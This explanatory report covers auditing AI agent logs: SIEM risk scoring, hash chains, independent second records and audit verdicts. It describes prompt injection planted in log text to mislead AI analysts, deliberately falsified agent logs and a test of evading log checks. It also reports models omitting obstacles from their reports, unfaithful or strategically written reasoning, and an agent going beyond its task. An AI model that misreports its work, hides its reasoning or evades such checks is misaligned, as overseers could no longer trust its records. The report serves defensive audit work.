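| 2. Draft a reply | 5 | 20 | No |
| 3. Refund 40 euros | 40 | 60 | No |
| 4. Export 12,000 records | 50 | 110 | Yes |
| 5. Email the file | 100 | 210 | Yes |

The total passes the threshold after the export, before the agent sends the email. However, the rule would also trigger on harmless work. An ordinary session in which the agent reads a record, drafts a reply and issues a refund adds 60 points, so the second such session of the day brings the total to 120. A busy support agent would trigger the rule every morning. But if the email were the agent's only action that day, its score of 100 would not trigger an alert, because the total must exceed 100.

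The mistake is to send every action to a risk index designed only for suspicious ones. The company could instead send only actions that score 50 or more, and add a separate rule that triggers an alert for any single action scoring at least 80. Ordinary sessions would then add nothing to the index, and the email would trigger an alert by itself. Thirty refunds of 40 euros would also add nothing, so the gateway would still need a limit on total refunds.

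The company also has to avoid counting the same action more than once. If both of the gateway's entries for each action contain a score, the session's total doubles from 210 to 420. The later correction from 100 to 85 should replace the first score, but a simple sum would count 185 for a single email. Duplicates from a failed delivery also inflate the total.

Another default rule depends on the variety of attack behaviour rather than a high total score. It requires at least three kinds over seven days, as classified in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It also requires at least four contributing sources, which Splunk describes as separate detections. A company that copies all its scores through one detection could therefore never trigger this rule.

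These rules are unlikely to stop the email, because Splunk updates its ready-made risk scores for users and machines only every 20 minutes, and an agent can export a file and send it within seconds. The gateway has to do the blocking. The SIEM can help the company limit the damage and notice patterns across systems.

### Shared accounts and machine speed

Adding up risk per identity works only if each agent has its own identity. Suppose ten support agents share a database account, and one of them exports the customer list. The database's log shows only the shared account, so the SIEM adds all ten agents' scores together. If the alert threshold is high enough to allow for the normal work of ten agents, the export might not trigger an alert.

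The simplest solution is a separate account for each agent. Where that isn't possible, every entry should include the agent and session identifiers, and the SIEM should group scores by them. Separate accounts don't help if an attacker takes over the agent's program. The attacker's commands may then appear under a legitimate service account, as Elastic points out in an analysis of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

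Many SIEMs also compare behaviour with a baseline of what is normal for a user or machine. Baselines built from human activity are of little use for agents, which work at night and make hundreds of requests a minute. An agent's baseline should come from that agent or others with the same task, and it needs to be rebuilt when the operator changes the model or tools.

Even a good baseline for speed can miss an attack. Elastic cites a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the intruding agent between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 3,500 a day. In a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day, this would add less than 4%. Elastic recommends rules that look for damaging outcomes, such as a program collecting passwords or contacting an unusual address, even when the program is an approved agent. It treats other signs, such as an agent repeating a command that had already succeeded, as context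 for an investigation, not as grounds for blocking.

SIEM vendors have begun to sell behavioural baselines for AI agents. Help Net Security's *Securonix enhances Unified Defense SIEM with AI agent detection* describes one such product, which looks for abnormal behaviour by people and AI agents. The announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so a buyer should ask to test the product on traffic from its own agents.

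### Metadata or full content

The exporter can send the whole entry or only metadata, such as the time, the tool and the verdict. The policy records that Docker (2026) streams to SIEMs contain only metadata. They include denied actions but never prompts, the agent's output or parameter values. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, hashes and labels with pointers to the content, because full logging of long runs is expensive.

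Metadata alone would not be enough to investigate the example, because an analyst could not tell who received the email or what was attached.

Sending full content to the SIEM creates a privacy problem, because the SIEM then holds a readable copy of customers' data that the company has to erase separately. Far more people can usually search a SIEM than can open the payload store.

For the support agent, the exporter should send the few facts the detection rules need: the recipient's domain, whether the address is on the approved list, the number of exported records, and a label for sensitive data. The full address in the CEF line above is useful if the company sets a deletion date for it in the SIEM. The message text and the file should stay in the payload store, and the SIEM should hold only their identifiers.

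Docker keeps the records in its own cloud service for 90 days, but the EU AI Act will require six months of retention for high-risk systems. A company that falls under that rule also has to store them somewhere else.

### When the SIEM counts as an off-host copy

A SIEM on another machine protects entries from an intruder who takes over the gateway. If the exporter sends a batch at least every 30 seconds, the email's entry leaves the gateway by about 14:08, and an intruder who breaks in at 14:12 cannot remove it from the SIEM. The exporter's password should only allow adding entries, because otherwise the intruder could use the password to delete them.

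This protection fails if one administrator, or someone with one stolen password, can delete entries from both systems. The company can check by listing who can delete from each system, including anyone who can grant themselves that permission. Anyone on both lists could remove the email from both systems.

A SIEM run by an outside provider offers more protection if the company cannot shorten the retention period or delete individual entries. If the company runs both systems, the second copy does little to convince outsiders, so the company still needs outside witnesses. The witnesses' checkpoints also help when the two copies disagree, because an investigator can check which version of entry 10 matches the checkpoint from 14:08.

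### Instructions hidden in log text

Log entries contain text that outsiders wrote, such as customers' messages, file names and email subjects, and even a simple parser can misread it. In CEF, a space separates one named value from the next, but values may also contain spaces. Suppose an attacker gets the agent to write an email with the subject "Customer list cn2=5", and the exporter includes that subject in the log entry. If the exporter doesn't escape the equals sign with a backslash, the SIEM may read 5 as the risk score.

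Some SIEMs now include AI analysts that sort alerts and summarise incidents. According to Help Net Security's *Exabeam brings AI-assisted security investigations to data that must stay on-premises*, Exabeam's own security team found that its AI handled an average case in about 10 minutes instead of five hours. A newer danger is that an AI analyst may follow instructions written in the log. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that designers should therefore assume an attacker can write text that appears word for word in the log.

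Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often this works. They generated artificial security logs and hid instructions in the entries that described attacks. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Each test contained 120 attack entries and 80 harmless ones.

The researchers tried four kinds of instruction. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions never made it classify an attack as harmless, and neither did instructions disguised as encoded text. The remaining two worked much better. One falsely claimed authority, for example by posing as a security administrator who had approved the entry. The other imitated the structure of the log, with a fake end marker followed by a fake verdict of "benign".

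The table shows how often the attacks succeeded under different defences. For summaries, success includes leaving out the attack or playing it down.

| Defence | False authority, classification | Fake structure, summary | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 27% |
| Labelled fields and a warning that they are untrusted | 15% | 75% | 17% |
| The labels and warning, plus a keyword filter | 22% | 27% | 13% |
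| The labels and warning, plus a fixed set of answers | 33% | 38% | 12% |

The averages make the defences look better than they are, because they include the disguised instructions that never worked. Without those, the average attack success rate is about 35% with no defence and 16% with fixed answers. The summary column matters more to a company that uses AI to summarise incidents, and there the best defence still let through more than a quarter of the attacks. Pandey and Bhujang did not test the keyword filter and the fixed answers together, use real logs, or let the attacker adapt after a failure. A current model might also resist the attacks better.

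The consequences are worse if the AI can act on what it reads. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes attacks in which planted log data led agents to compromise the computer systems they were managing. A filter that accounted for the data's structure blocked these attacks without harming the agents' normal work.

Another defence is to keep free text away from the AI. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes a format that gives the AI structured facts and replaces any free text with a reference and a hash. None of the 50 attacks on each configuration succeeded, although the true success rate could still be up to about 6%. The format also cuts the text the model has to process by 89%. But an AI that never reads the customer's message can't find the hidden instruction that caused the leak, so a person or a separate model that can't take actions has to examine the message.

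Ordinary code can also check the AI's conclusions. In *PocketAgents* (2026), before the system acts on an AI report, a program checks that every target in the report appears in the data the AI received. This stops the AI from blocking a machine it made up, but it would not catch a false conclusion that the email was harmless, because the email is in the data.

The support company would be safest letting the AI analyst raise an alert's priority but not lower it or close the alert. If the email claimed that a manager had approved the mailing, the fixed rule for scores of 80 or more would still send the case to a person, who could check for the approval in a system that the agent cannot write to. The drawback is that the AI could not dismiss false alarms for high-risk actions.

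## What a passed integrity check proves

Suppose a verifier checks the support agent's log and finds that every hash matches, the signatures are valid, and the log agrees with a checkpoint that an outside witness signed at 14:08. This result supports only three of the seven conclusions that the company's lawyer might want to draw from it.

| Conclusion | Does the check support it? | Limits, or what else an auditor needs |
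|---|---|---|
| The entries are unchanged | Yes, through hashes, signatures and the checkpoint | Changes made before the checkpoint can go unnoticed |
| They are in order | Yes, because each entry contains the hash of the one before | This is the order in which the recorder wrote them |
| They existed by a certain time | Yes, through a dated signature from a witness or timestamping authority | They may be older |
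| Every action is recorded | No | A record that the operator's side did not write |
| Each entry is true | No | Evidence from the systems or people the action affected |
| A person authorised the action | No | A permission for this exact action, held in a separate system |
| The agent acted for the stated reason | No | No record settles this, but rerunning the session can help |

The claim that the log is unchanged depends heavily on the checkpoint, because without it the holder of the signing key could rewrite the log undetected. Dai and colleagues therefore do not count a chain as checkable by an outsider if the harness signs its own record.

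The dated signature proves that the email's entry existed by 14:08, but the recorder could have written it earlier, for example at noon. To show that an entry is not older than it appears, the recorder can include in it a value that nobody could have predicted, such as the witness's latest signature.

The check cannot support the other four conclusions because it compares the log only with its own earlier state, not with events outside the log.

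Entries can be missing without any dishonesty. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that when several programs wrote to one log at the same time, 9.66% of the records silently disappeared with two writers and 31.32% with eight. A hash chain built afterwards from the surviving entries will still verify. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built avoids this fault by sending all entries through a single writer.

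An entry can also be false when it is written. If a payment tool returns "success" for a refund that the bank later rejects, the log will preserve the "success". The model's own accounts of its work need even more caution. OpenAI's system card for the GPT-6.2 models, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that these models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

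### Three verdicts on a claim

Zhao offers a method for checking what companies say about their agents. A claim is auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period it covers
- the records that would settle it and who writes them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test regardless of what the logs contain. The test comes from professional assurance work, where practitioners ask before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is available.

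If the claim is that every action in a certain group met a policy, there are three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one authenticated action broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action and that each one complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

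### Two histories with the same log

Zhao uses a simplified model to prove that some claims must remain undecidable. The model treats the agent and its team as a single audited party, which keeps its own log and can add signatures to it. This party can omit actions but never invents them. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately records everything that passes through it, and the audited party cannot change those records.

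Suppose a company claims that every email its agent sent last month had a person's approval, and the auditor has only the agent's log. The proof compares two possible histories of that month:

1. In one history, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with approval. The claim is true.
2. In the other, it also sends email *c* without approval, and nobody logs it. The claim is false.
3. The agent's log contains only *a* and *b* in both histories, so any rule that reads only this log must give the same verdict on both.
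4. "Supported" would be wrong where the agent sent *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it did not. The only safe verdict is "undecidable".

Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints cannot distinguish the two histories, because they cover the same two entries in both. A longer log does not help either, since the agent could always have taken one more action that nobody logged. The mail gateway's log would distinguish the histories, because *c* would appear in it. The experiment by Dai and colleagues with falsified records had the result expected from this argument.

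Under the proof's strict standard, a rule must never be wrong. Zhao's model leaves out sampling, which professional auditors often use. If an auditor picked 1,000 deliveries at random from the gateway's log and found a matching entry for each in the agent's log, the auditor could be 95% confident that the agent's log was missing fewer than 0.3% of the gateway's deliveries. The sample has to come from the gateway's log, because a sample from the agent's own log could never include a missing entry.

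### Why one exception is enough

A claim about every action, such as "every email was approved", is much easier to refute than to prove. If the gateway's log contains email *c* and a complete log of approvals contains none that covers it, the claim is false, whatever other entries the gateway's log is missing.

Sometimes the company's own log is enough to disprove its claim. If the support company claimed that its agent never sends customer files to outside addresses, the entry for the email would refute that. A missing approval is harder to prove than a forbidden action, because the auditor also has to know that the approval log is complete.

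This reasoning holds only if the audited party never invents an action. Companies have little reason to fabricate evidence against themselves, but a faulty harness or an intruder might log an action that never happened. So the auditor should still look for the email in the mail server's log.

### One email claim in five states

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with a hypothetical teaching example. A firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version is narrower: every email with an attachment that the firm's agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a grant for that recipient and attachment before the email is sent. The auditable claim leaves out emails without attachments, so even a "supported" verdict would not confirm the firm's original statement.

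The relevant records are the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. The case considers five states of the evidence:

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which permits email to any domain and includes an approval step | Undecidable for March, because a configuration does not show what the agent sent |
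| B | The server logged a person's approval of email tx-19 at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged its delivery at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and hash | This email complied, but the March claim needs a match for every other delivery |
| C | The agent's log has a chat confirmation for email tx-23, and the gateway logged its delivery, but the server's complete log has no grant for it | The March claim is contradicted |
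| D | The agent's log names no grant for email tx-31, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's log passes its integrity check and contains three emails, but the gateway's log contains four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

State E is the clearest example of a valid log that may be incomplete. The agent may have sent the fourth email through a path that wasn't logged, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The firm could have ruled out the last possibility by giving the agent its own account.

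The verdict in state C depends on having a complete log from before tx-23. P-7 lets a person approve a batch of documents in advance, so the server could have issued a grant for tx-23 well before the agent sent it. If the lost hour in state D had come before tx-23, the missing grant could have been in that hour's log, and the log would no longer contradict the March claim.

State D also creates a bad incentive, because a firm that loses a damaging log gets "undecidable" instead of "contradicted". Zhao treats the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure but leaves open who should bear the uncertainty. A customer could settle this in the contract, for example with a clause that treats a lost approval record as a missing approval.

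Zhao has not tested the method. The paper outlines a test in which researchers would plant known violations, delete some of the records, re-sign the shortened log and count the correct verdicts.

### Evidence that a person approved

In the running example, the support company finds a manager's approval two days after the email. The approval's value as evidence depends on what it specifies. An approval for "the November mailing" would not show that the manager agreed to this recipient or to sending a file of 12,000 customers.

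Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approval field contain a signature or token that ties the approver's identity to the specific action, not just a line of text. *Janus* (2026), a paper on a system that records evidence before an agent acts, traces the same principle to dynamic linking, a rule in payment regulation that makes a customer's approval of an online payment valid only for a particular amount and payee. Tying an approval to a specific action is easy to get wrong, and the paper reports a gap of this kind in its own system.

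The company's log has no trace of the manager's approval until 14 November, so its checkpoints cannot show that the approval existed before the email on 12 November. Somebody could have written it after the email and backdated it. If the manager had used a separate authorization server that also sent checkpoints to a witness, a checkpoint from before 14:07 on 12 November could rule this out.

Even a well-documented grant shows only that somebody used the manager's account. Zhao's model assumes this was the account holder, but it could have been a colleague who knew the password. The grant also cannot show what the manager understood.

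Asking people to approve every action separately may worsen their understanding. Zhao warns that it could encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion without checking it. One approval for a clearly defined batch reduces this risk, and an auditor can still check each email against that approval.

### What a bare action log cannot answer

Some legal questions cannot be answered even from a complete and accurate log. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers a bare action log that shows only which action occurred, when, and whether the system permitted it. Such a log cannot answer four questions:

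| Question | What the log would also need |
|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | Labels for the type of data and for channels that lead outside |
| Could a human have intervened? | Who had the authority to stop the action, and how long they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | A link showing whether the data sent came from the restricted source |
| Was the agent's delegated authority valid when it was used? | When the authority began and ended, what it covered, and whether anyone had revoked it |

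Janssen argues that the log needs both a label that places an event in a legal category and a link between the relevant events. Suppose one agent reads confidential documents about a takeover and another sends messages to a trading desk, both with permission. The company has a problem only if information from the documents reached the messages, and two separate log entries don't show whether it did.

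The support agent's log is better than a bare one because matching hashes link the exported file to the email's attachment. But the email's entry doesn't label the file as containing personal data. The entry also records that the email took 0.36 seconds and required no approval, so nobody could realistically have stopped it once it started. The log does not show whether anyone could have stopped the agent after the export.

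Janssen's result is partly true by definition, since it assumes that the bare log lacks the necessary information. Nian and colleagues similarly found that a rule is undecidable if a required field is missing. The practical question is how often real logs have these gaps. Janssen has designed an experiment that would give one panel of experts a bare log, a second panel a log with links, and a third a log with links and labels, but the July 2026 report contains no results.

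Labels and links make a log easier to interpret but not more accurate, as Janssen acknowledges. Someone can apply the wrong label, and a link can disappear when an agent summarises a document or a person retypes its contents.

### Whether to log the agent's reasoning

An investigator will also want to know why the agent sent the email. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called a chain of thought, and an operator could log this text. ASIS International's *How to Set-Up Your Reasoning Forensics Black Box*, an article from an association of security professionals, recommends logging details of the reasoning behind every high-impact action:

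- the policy or "training cluster" that the agent cites as its main reason
- the top three alternatives it rejected
- the estimated probability that the decision will succeed
- a hash of every external file it read in the previous ten minutes

The article argues that ordinary logs capture what an agent did but not why. It recommends isolated write-once storage for the records and says these records provide a "legal safe harbor", meaning protection from liability. It cites no law that grants such protection, and a company cannot create it by adopting an internal standard.

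The file hashes are the most useful part of the proposal, because an investigator can check them against the files. The stated reason and the rejected alternatives are the model's statements about itself. The "training cluster" is especially doubtful, since a model has no established way to look up which part of its training led to a decision.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave model reasoning out of the Agent Flight Recorder because of concerns about consistency, privacy and contracts. Those concerns would apply even if models' explanations were always perfectly accurate.

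For many commercial models, the operator cannot log the full reasoning. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, explains that no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but recent Claude models omit even this by default. Operators who run an open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss on their own machines can log the raw reasoning.

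A summary of the reasoning is weaker evidence than the original. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that summarising can remove hedging and changes of mind or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. It could easily remove the rejected alternatives that ASIS aims to preserve.

### How often stated reasons are incomplete

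Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects what drives the answer. In a common method, they ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency.

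Young also used a keyword search to look for acknowledgments of the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. An operator that logs only the agent's final explanation could therefore miss an influence acknowledged in the reasoning.

These tests may overcount unfaithful explanations. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that, for some models, other measures rated more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations as faithful.

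The difficulty of the task also matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but that a model can keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. Sending an email requires little thought, so the support agent's stated reasons for sending one may be less reliable than its reasoning on a hard problem.

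Newer models also have more control over how they write their reasoning. When OpenAI told models to change how they write it, GPT-6 Astra did so 60.9% of the time for texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, but also rates Astra as better aligned overall.

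### Reasoning as a lead

Reading an agent's reasoning can make a reviewer less likely to notice a violation. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The reviewer missed 19% of them when it read only the actions, but 51% when it also read the full reasoning. The published results do not include an explanation for the difference or the number of records, and two models from the same family may overlook the same problems. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped reviewers find problems that they could not find from the actions alone.

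Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that reviewed analyses of software flaws. The reviewers had the original code, the reasoning and the correct answer, but they identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one case, every reviewer accepted a technical explanation that human experts rejected.

Still, discarding the reasoning could leave investigators with much less evidence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an investigation of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, said that a lack of reasoning transcripts would have greatly hampered his work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026). In the AI Security Institute's tests, Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning before going beyond them, which its actions alone would not have revealed.

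The support company should therefore keep the reasoning if it can, but store it separately from the action log, with stricter access and an early deletion date. It should label each text as the original or a summary. A reviewer should judge the actions before reading the reasoning, so that a plausible explanation does not influence the initial judgement.

The reasoning is most useful when it points to something an investigator can check. If the support agent wrote that a manager had approved the mailing, the investigator should look for the grant. If it wrote that the customer had asked for the file, the investigator should read the customer's message.

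To find out whether that message caused the leak, the company can rerun the session many times in a test environment, with and without the message. If the agent exports the customer list only when the message is present, that is much stronger evidence that the message caused the leak than anything the agent wrote. The company should run this test before the supplier retires the model, because it needs the same model version, tools and documents.

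## Finding omitted and invented entries with a second record

If the support agent's harness never logs the email to the outside address, no integrity check will reveal the omission, because a log that one party writes about itself cannot show what that party left out. Finding the omission requires comparing the log with another party's record of the same actions. In a study first released in September 2026 and later extended, Dai and colleagues tested how well such a comparison works.

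### Sixteen frameworks and 28 falsified logs

The researchers first looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. None of the sixteen frameworks kept one. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and three had only an append-only log written by the framework itself, in one case with a checksum that the framework also computed. A language model made these judgements from the source code and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from a second company also found no such record in any framework. Human reviewers agreed with the first model on the one framework that the two models rated differently, but no human checked the other fifteen verdicts. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

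The researchers then added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming assistant, and modified aider so that it falsified the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a statement the model had never made, saying that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Unmodified SWE-agent omitted tool calls from its log in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model made 412 calls in total, and 37 (9%) were missing from the log. SWE-agent had refused 21 of these because the model put several calls into one reply, and 14 because they contained an argument that SWE-agent does not accept. The other two remain unexplained. The 35 refused calls never ran, but an auditor still needs a record of them, for the same reason that a log should include blocked emails.

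Among 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses, the researchers found only 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. However, a reader can't tell from a log alone whether it is one of the 33.

### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader can spot a false log. They copied 115 logs from programming tasks and used a script to remove, change or add one entry in each copy. When Claude Sonnet 5 saw both versions side by side, it picked the altered one 57.5% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing.

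Three AI models and a panel of 20 people then read the logs one at a time. Three panel members read each log, and the majority decided.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most altered logs but also flagged two in five unaltered ones. Claude had the best balance between catching altered logs and avoiding false alarms, but it still missed half of the altered logs and flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. If only 1% of logs were altered, Claude would raise about ten false alarms for every altered log it caught.

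Omissions were especially hard to find. The researchers asked two of the models directly whether aider's logs were faithful accounts. Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both flagged the invented statement more often, Claude in all 14 logs and DeepSeek in 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented statement as the agent's own report all 14 times.

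The models also overstated how many of the passages they cited rested on more than the agent's own words. Claude's own figure was 87%, while a mechanical check found 69%. For DeepSeek the figures were 94% and 48%, and for Gemini 96% and 41%. Yet given the log, the models correctly identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs. An AI analyst that explains an incident convincingly may therefore still be wrong about how well the log supports its explanation.

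Stronger models than these three already exist and might detect more. But if a harness leaves out an entry without disturbing anything around it, no model can detect the omission by reading the log alone.

### Comparing two records in both directions

The remedy that Dai and colleagues propose relies on two things a harness cannot avoid: it has to call the model, and it has to act on its surroundings. Their system records both from outside the harness:

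1. All traffic between the harness and the model passes through a proxy, a program in the middle that logs every request and reply.
2. A monitor on the machine logs every process that starts, the code with which it exits, and every file that changes.
3. Both write to an append-only database with hash chains, and a public timestamping authority dates the latest hash. The harness has no access to these entries.
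4. A program splits the second record and the harness's log into units. A unit is one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output.
5. The omission check looks for each unit of model traffic from the second record in the harness's log. Anything it cannot find is a possible omission.
6. The reverse check looks for each unit of the harness's log in the second record. Anything it cannot find is a possible invention or a changed entry.

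Both checks are necessary because neither would have found the kind of falsehood the other did. In the aider runs, the omission check found the missing reply in all 14 logs that lacked it, and the reverse check found the invented statement in all 14 logs that contained it.

The comparison looks for matching text and requires no judgement about what is plausible. Apart from the matching rules, the system takes about 230 lines of code. Each log format needs its own rule of 15 to 26 lines for splitting the file into units. Some formats also need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself, such as error messages. These exemptions depend on where the text appears in the log rather than on its wording, which a dishonest harness could imitate.

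### Results on logs the rules had never met

An auditor seeing a log for the first time has to use existing rules. In the test closest to this, Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The two checks reported 64 of 66 alterations: 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 changes and all 19 inventions. The reverse check flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The omission check correctly flagged 15 of them, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

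The table includes the other tests:

| Test | False logs reported | Honest logs flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| aider falsifies its own log | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered copies of the logs used to write the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Altered copies of new logs, some exemptions added later | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 at first, then 1 |
| Altered copies of new logs, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
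| Two more harnesses under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm rate is less convincing than the detection result of 109 out of 115. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the researchers would have flagged 37 honest logs, or 32%. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness saves the last tool output when a run ends but never sends it to the model, so the proxy has no copy. The researchers had exempted this case in advance for one log format, and they extended the exemption to two more after reading the logs. This reduced the false alarms to one, but the extended exemption may work less well on new logs because it was written to fit these.

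The test with fixed rules removes this doubt, but the test was small. It produced no false alarms on 84 honest logs, yet the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%, and the detection rate could be as low as 90%. The reverse check flagged all 199 honest logs when the researchers compared them with the second record of a different task, so the rules were not simply too lenient to flag anything.

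The last row of the table depends on a correction to the scoring program. One harness, opencode, stores its log in a database, and the program chosen in advance could not read the exported text properly. That program found only 3 of 8 omissions, while the corrected version found all 8. Without the correction, the result would be 47 of 56.

To test whether a dishonest harness could evade the rules by studying them, the researchers gave an AI model the rules and the second record and asked it to add an invented entry to each of 100 logs without being detected. All 65 attempts with new text failed. The other 35 repeated something the logged model had really said, and all of them passed because the reverse check tested only whether the text existed somewhere in the second record. A stricter rule lets each recorded unit account for only one log entry, except for tool outputs that a harness may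 legitimately store twice. This rule caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 honest logs from one harness.

The same weakness could affect the support agent. If the agent issued one refund of 40 euros and its log contained two identical entries for it, a check that only looked for a 40-euro refund in the payment provider's records would accept both entries.

### When the harness also lies to the model

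A harness can keep a record of model traffic from exposing a false log entry by sending the model the same false information. Dai and colleagues built such a harness and ran it 14 times. Whenever a software test failed, the harness changed the output to show a pass and sent that to both the model and the log. The proxy therefore recorded the false result too, and its record matched the log.

The monitor on the machine recorded how the test process actually ended. It exposed the lie in all 11 runs where the test had failed and raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

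In two of the 14 runs, the agent failed to fix the software. Claude correctly said so after reading the harness's log alone, but when it also had the second record, it wrongly said the fault was fixed. Two runs are very few, but they illustrate why agreement between records is weak evidence when both draw on the same source. To check a refund, the support company would need the payment provider's record, because the model traffic shows only what the harness sent the model about the payment.

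### The model provider's copies

The second record protects against a dishonest harness, but the operator runs the proxy, the monitor and the database. An operator who wanted to hide the export could delete its entries from the harness's log and the second record, then rebuild both hash chains.

The model provider may have its own copy of the model calls, which the operator cannot change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the proxy's record byte for byte, and the two checks reached the same findings from either source. The provider's copies are useful to someone who suspects the support company of falsifying its records, because the company would have to persuade the provider to falsify its copies too.

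Provider copies are not always available. With the two harnesses added later, which receive the model's replies as a stream, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for one and 234 of 316 for the other. The researchers tested only one provider and fetched the 708 copies within 24 hours, so their results don't show whether copies would still exist when a dispute begins months later. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no outside provider to supply copies.

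The copies also cover only the conversation with the model. They could show that the model generated a request to send an email to the outside address, but not that the email left the company. An auditor should get the copies directly from the provider, because the operator could tamper with any it handles, just as it could with the log.

### Short coding tasks and other limits

The evidence comes from one operator, five harnesses and 14 programming tasks that each lasted at most seven minutes. An agent that works for days or deals with customers might produce logs that are harder to split and match. The programming agents also did most of their work on one machine, where a monitor could record it. The support agent acts mainly through other companies' services and the company's own database, so its second record would have to come from several places.

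Some entries escape both checks. The reverse check does not cover prompts the harness writes, so a harness could invent a customer's message in its log. In the fixed-rule test of three harnesses, the checks missed only one changed entry, which replaced "failed" with "passed" in a run's last tool output. The harness never sent that output to the model.

Comparing two records can't reveal an action that is missing from both. Dai and colleagues reduced this risk by confining the GPT-5.5 runs to a network whose only exit was the proxy, and no connection that bypassed it succeeded. Without this restriction, a harness could call a different model or send data out directly.

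The second record needs a moderate amount of storage, about 1.08 times the space of the harness's log, mostly because it includes a complete copy of that log. The prototype used 2.78 times the space because two harnesses rewrite their whole log file at every step and the prototype kept each version. The proxy adds a median of about one millisecond per model call. Privacy is a bigger problem for the support company, because the model traffic contains customers' messages and needs its own deletion schedule. Zhao recommends that a second record contain only the fields an auditor needs to reach a verdict.

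### Gateways with attested software

Another proposed remedy is to make the program that writes the log trustworthy. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) call a record complete "by construction" if no covered action can take effect before its entry is stored. Telling the agent to log its own actions does not meet this standard, because a fault could let the agent act without logging the action.

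K-Veritas commits an entry before each tool call, and an outside service signs the record but receives only hashes. The tool is ordinary software on the user's machine, so a tampered operating system can feed it false information, as its paper acknowledges. *Tracekit Box* (2026) moves the recorder out of the agent's reach. The agent runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and a program outside it approves every command submitted through the system and every outgoing connection. The record also includes a count of any outcomes it failed to capture. The design protects against a hostile agent, but whoever controls the host machine can still replace the recorder.

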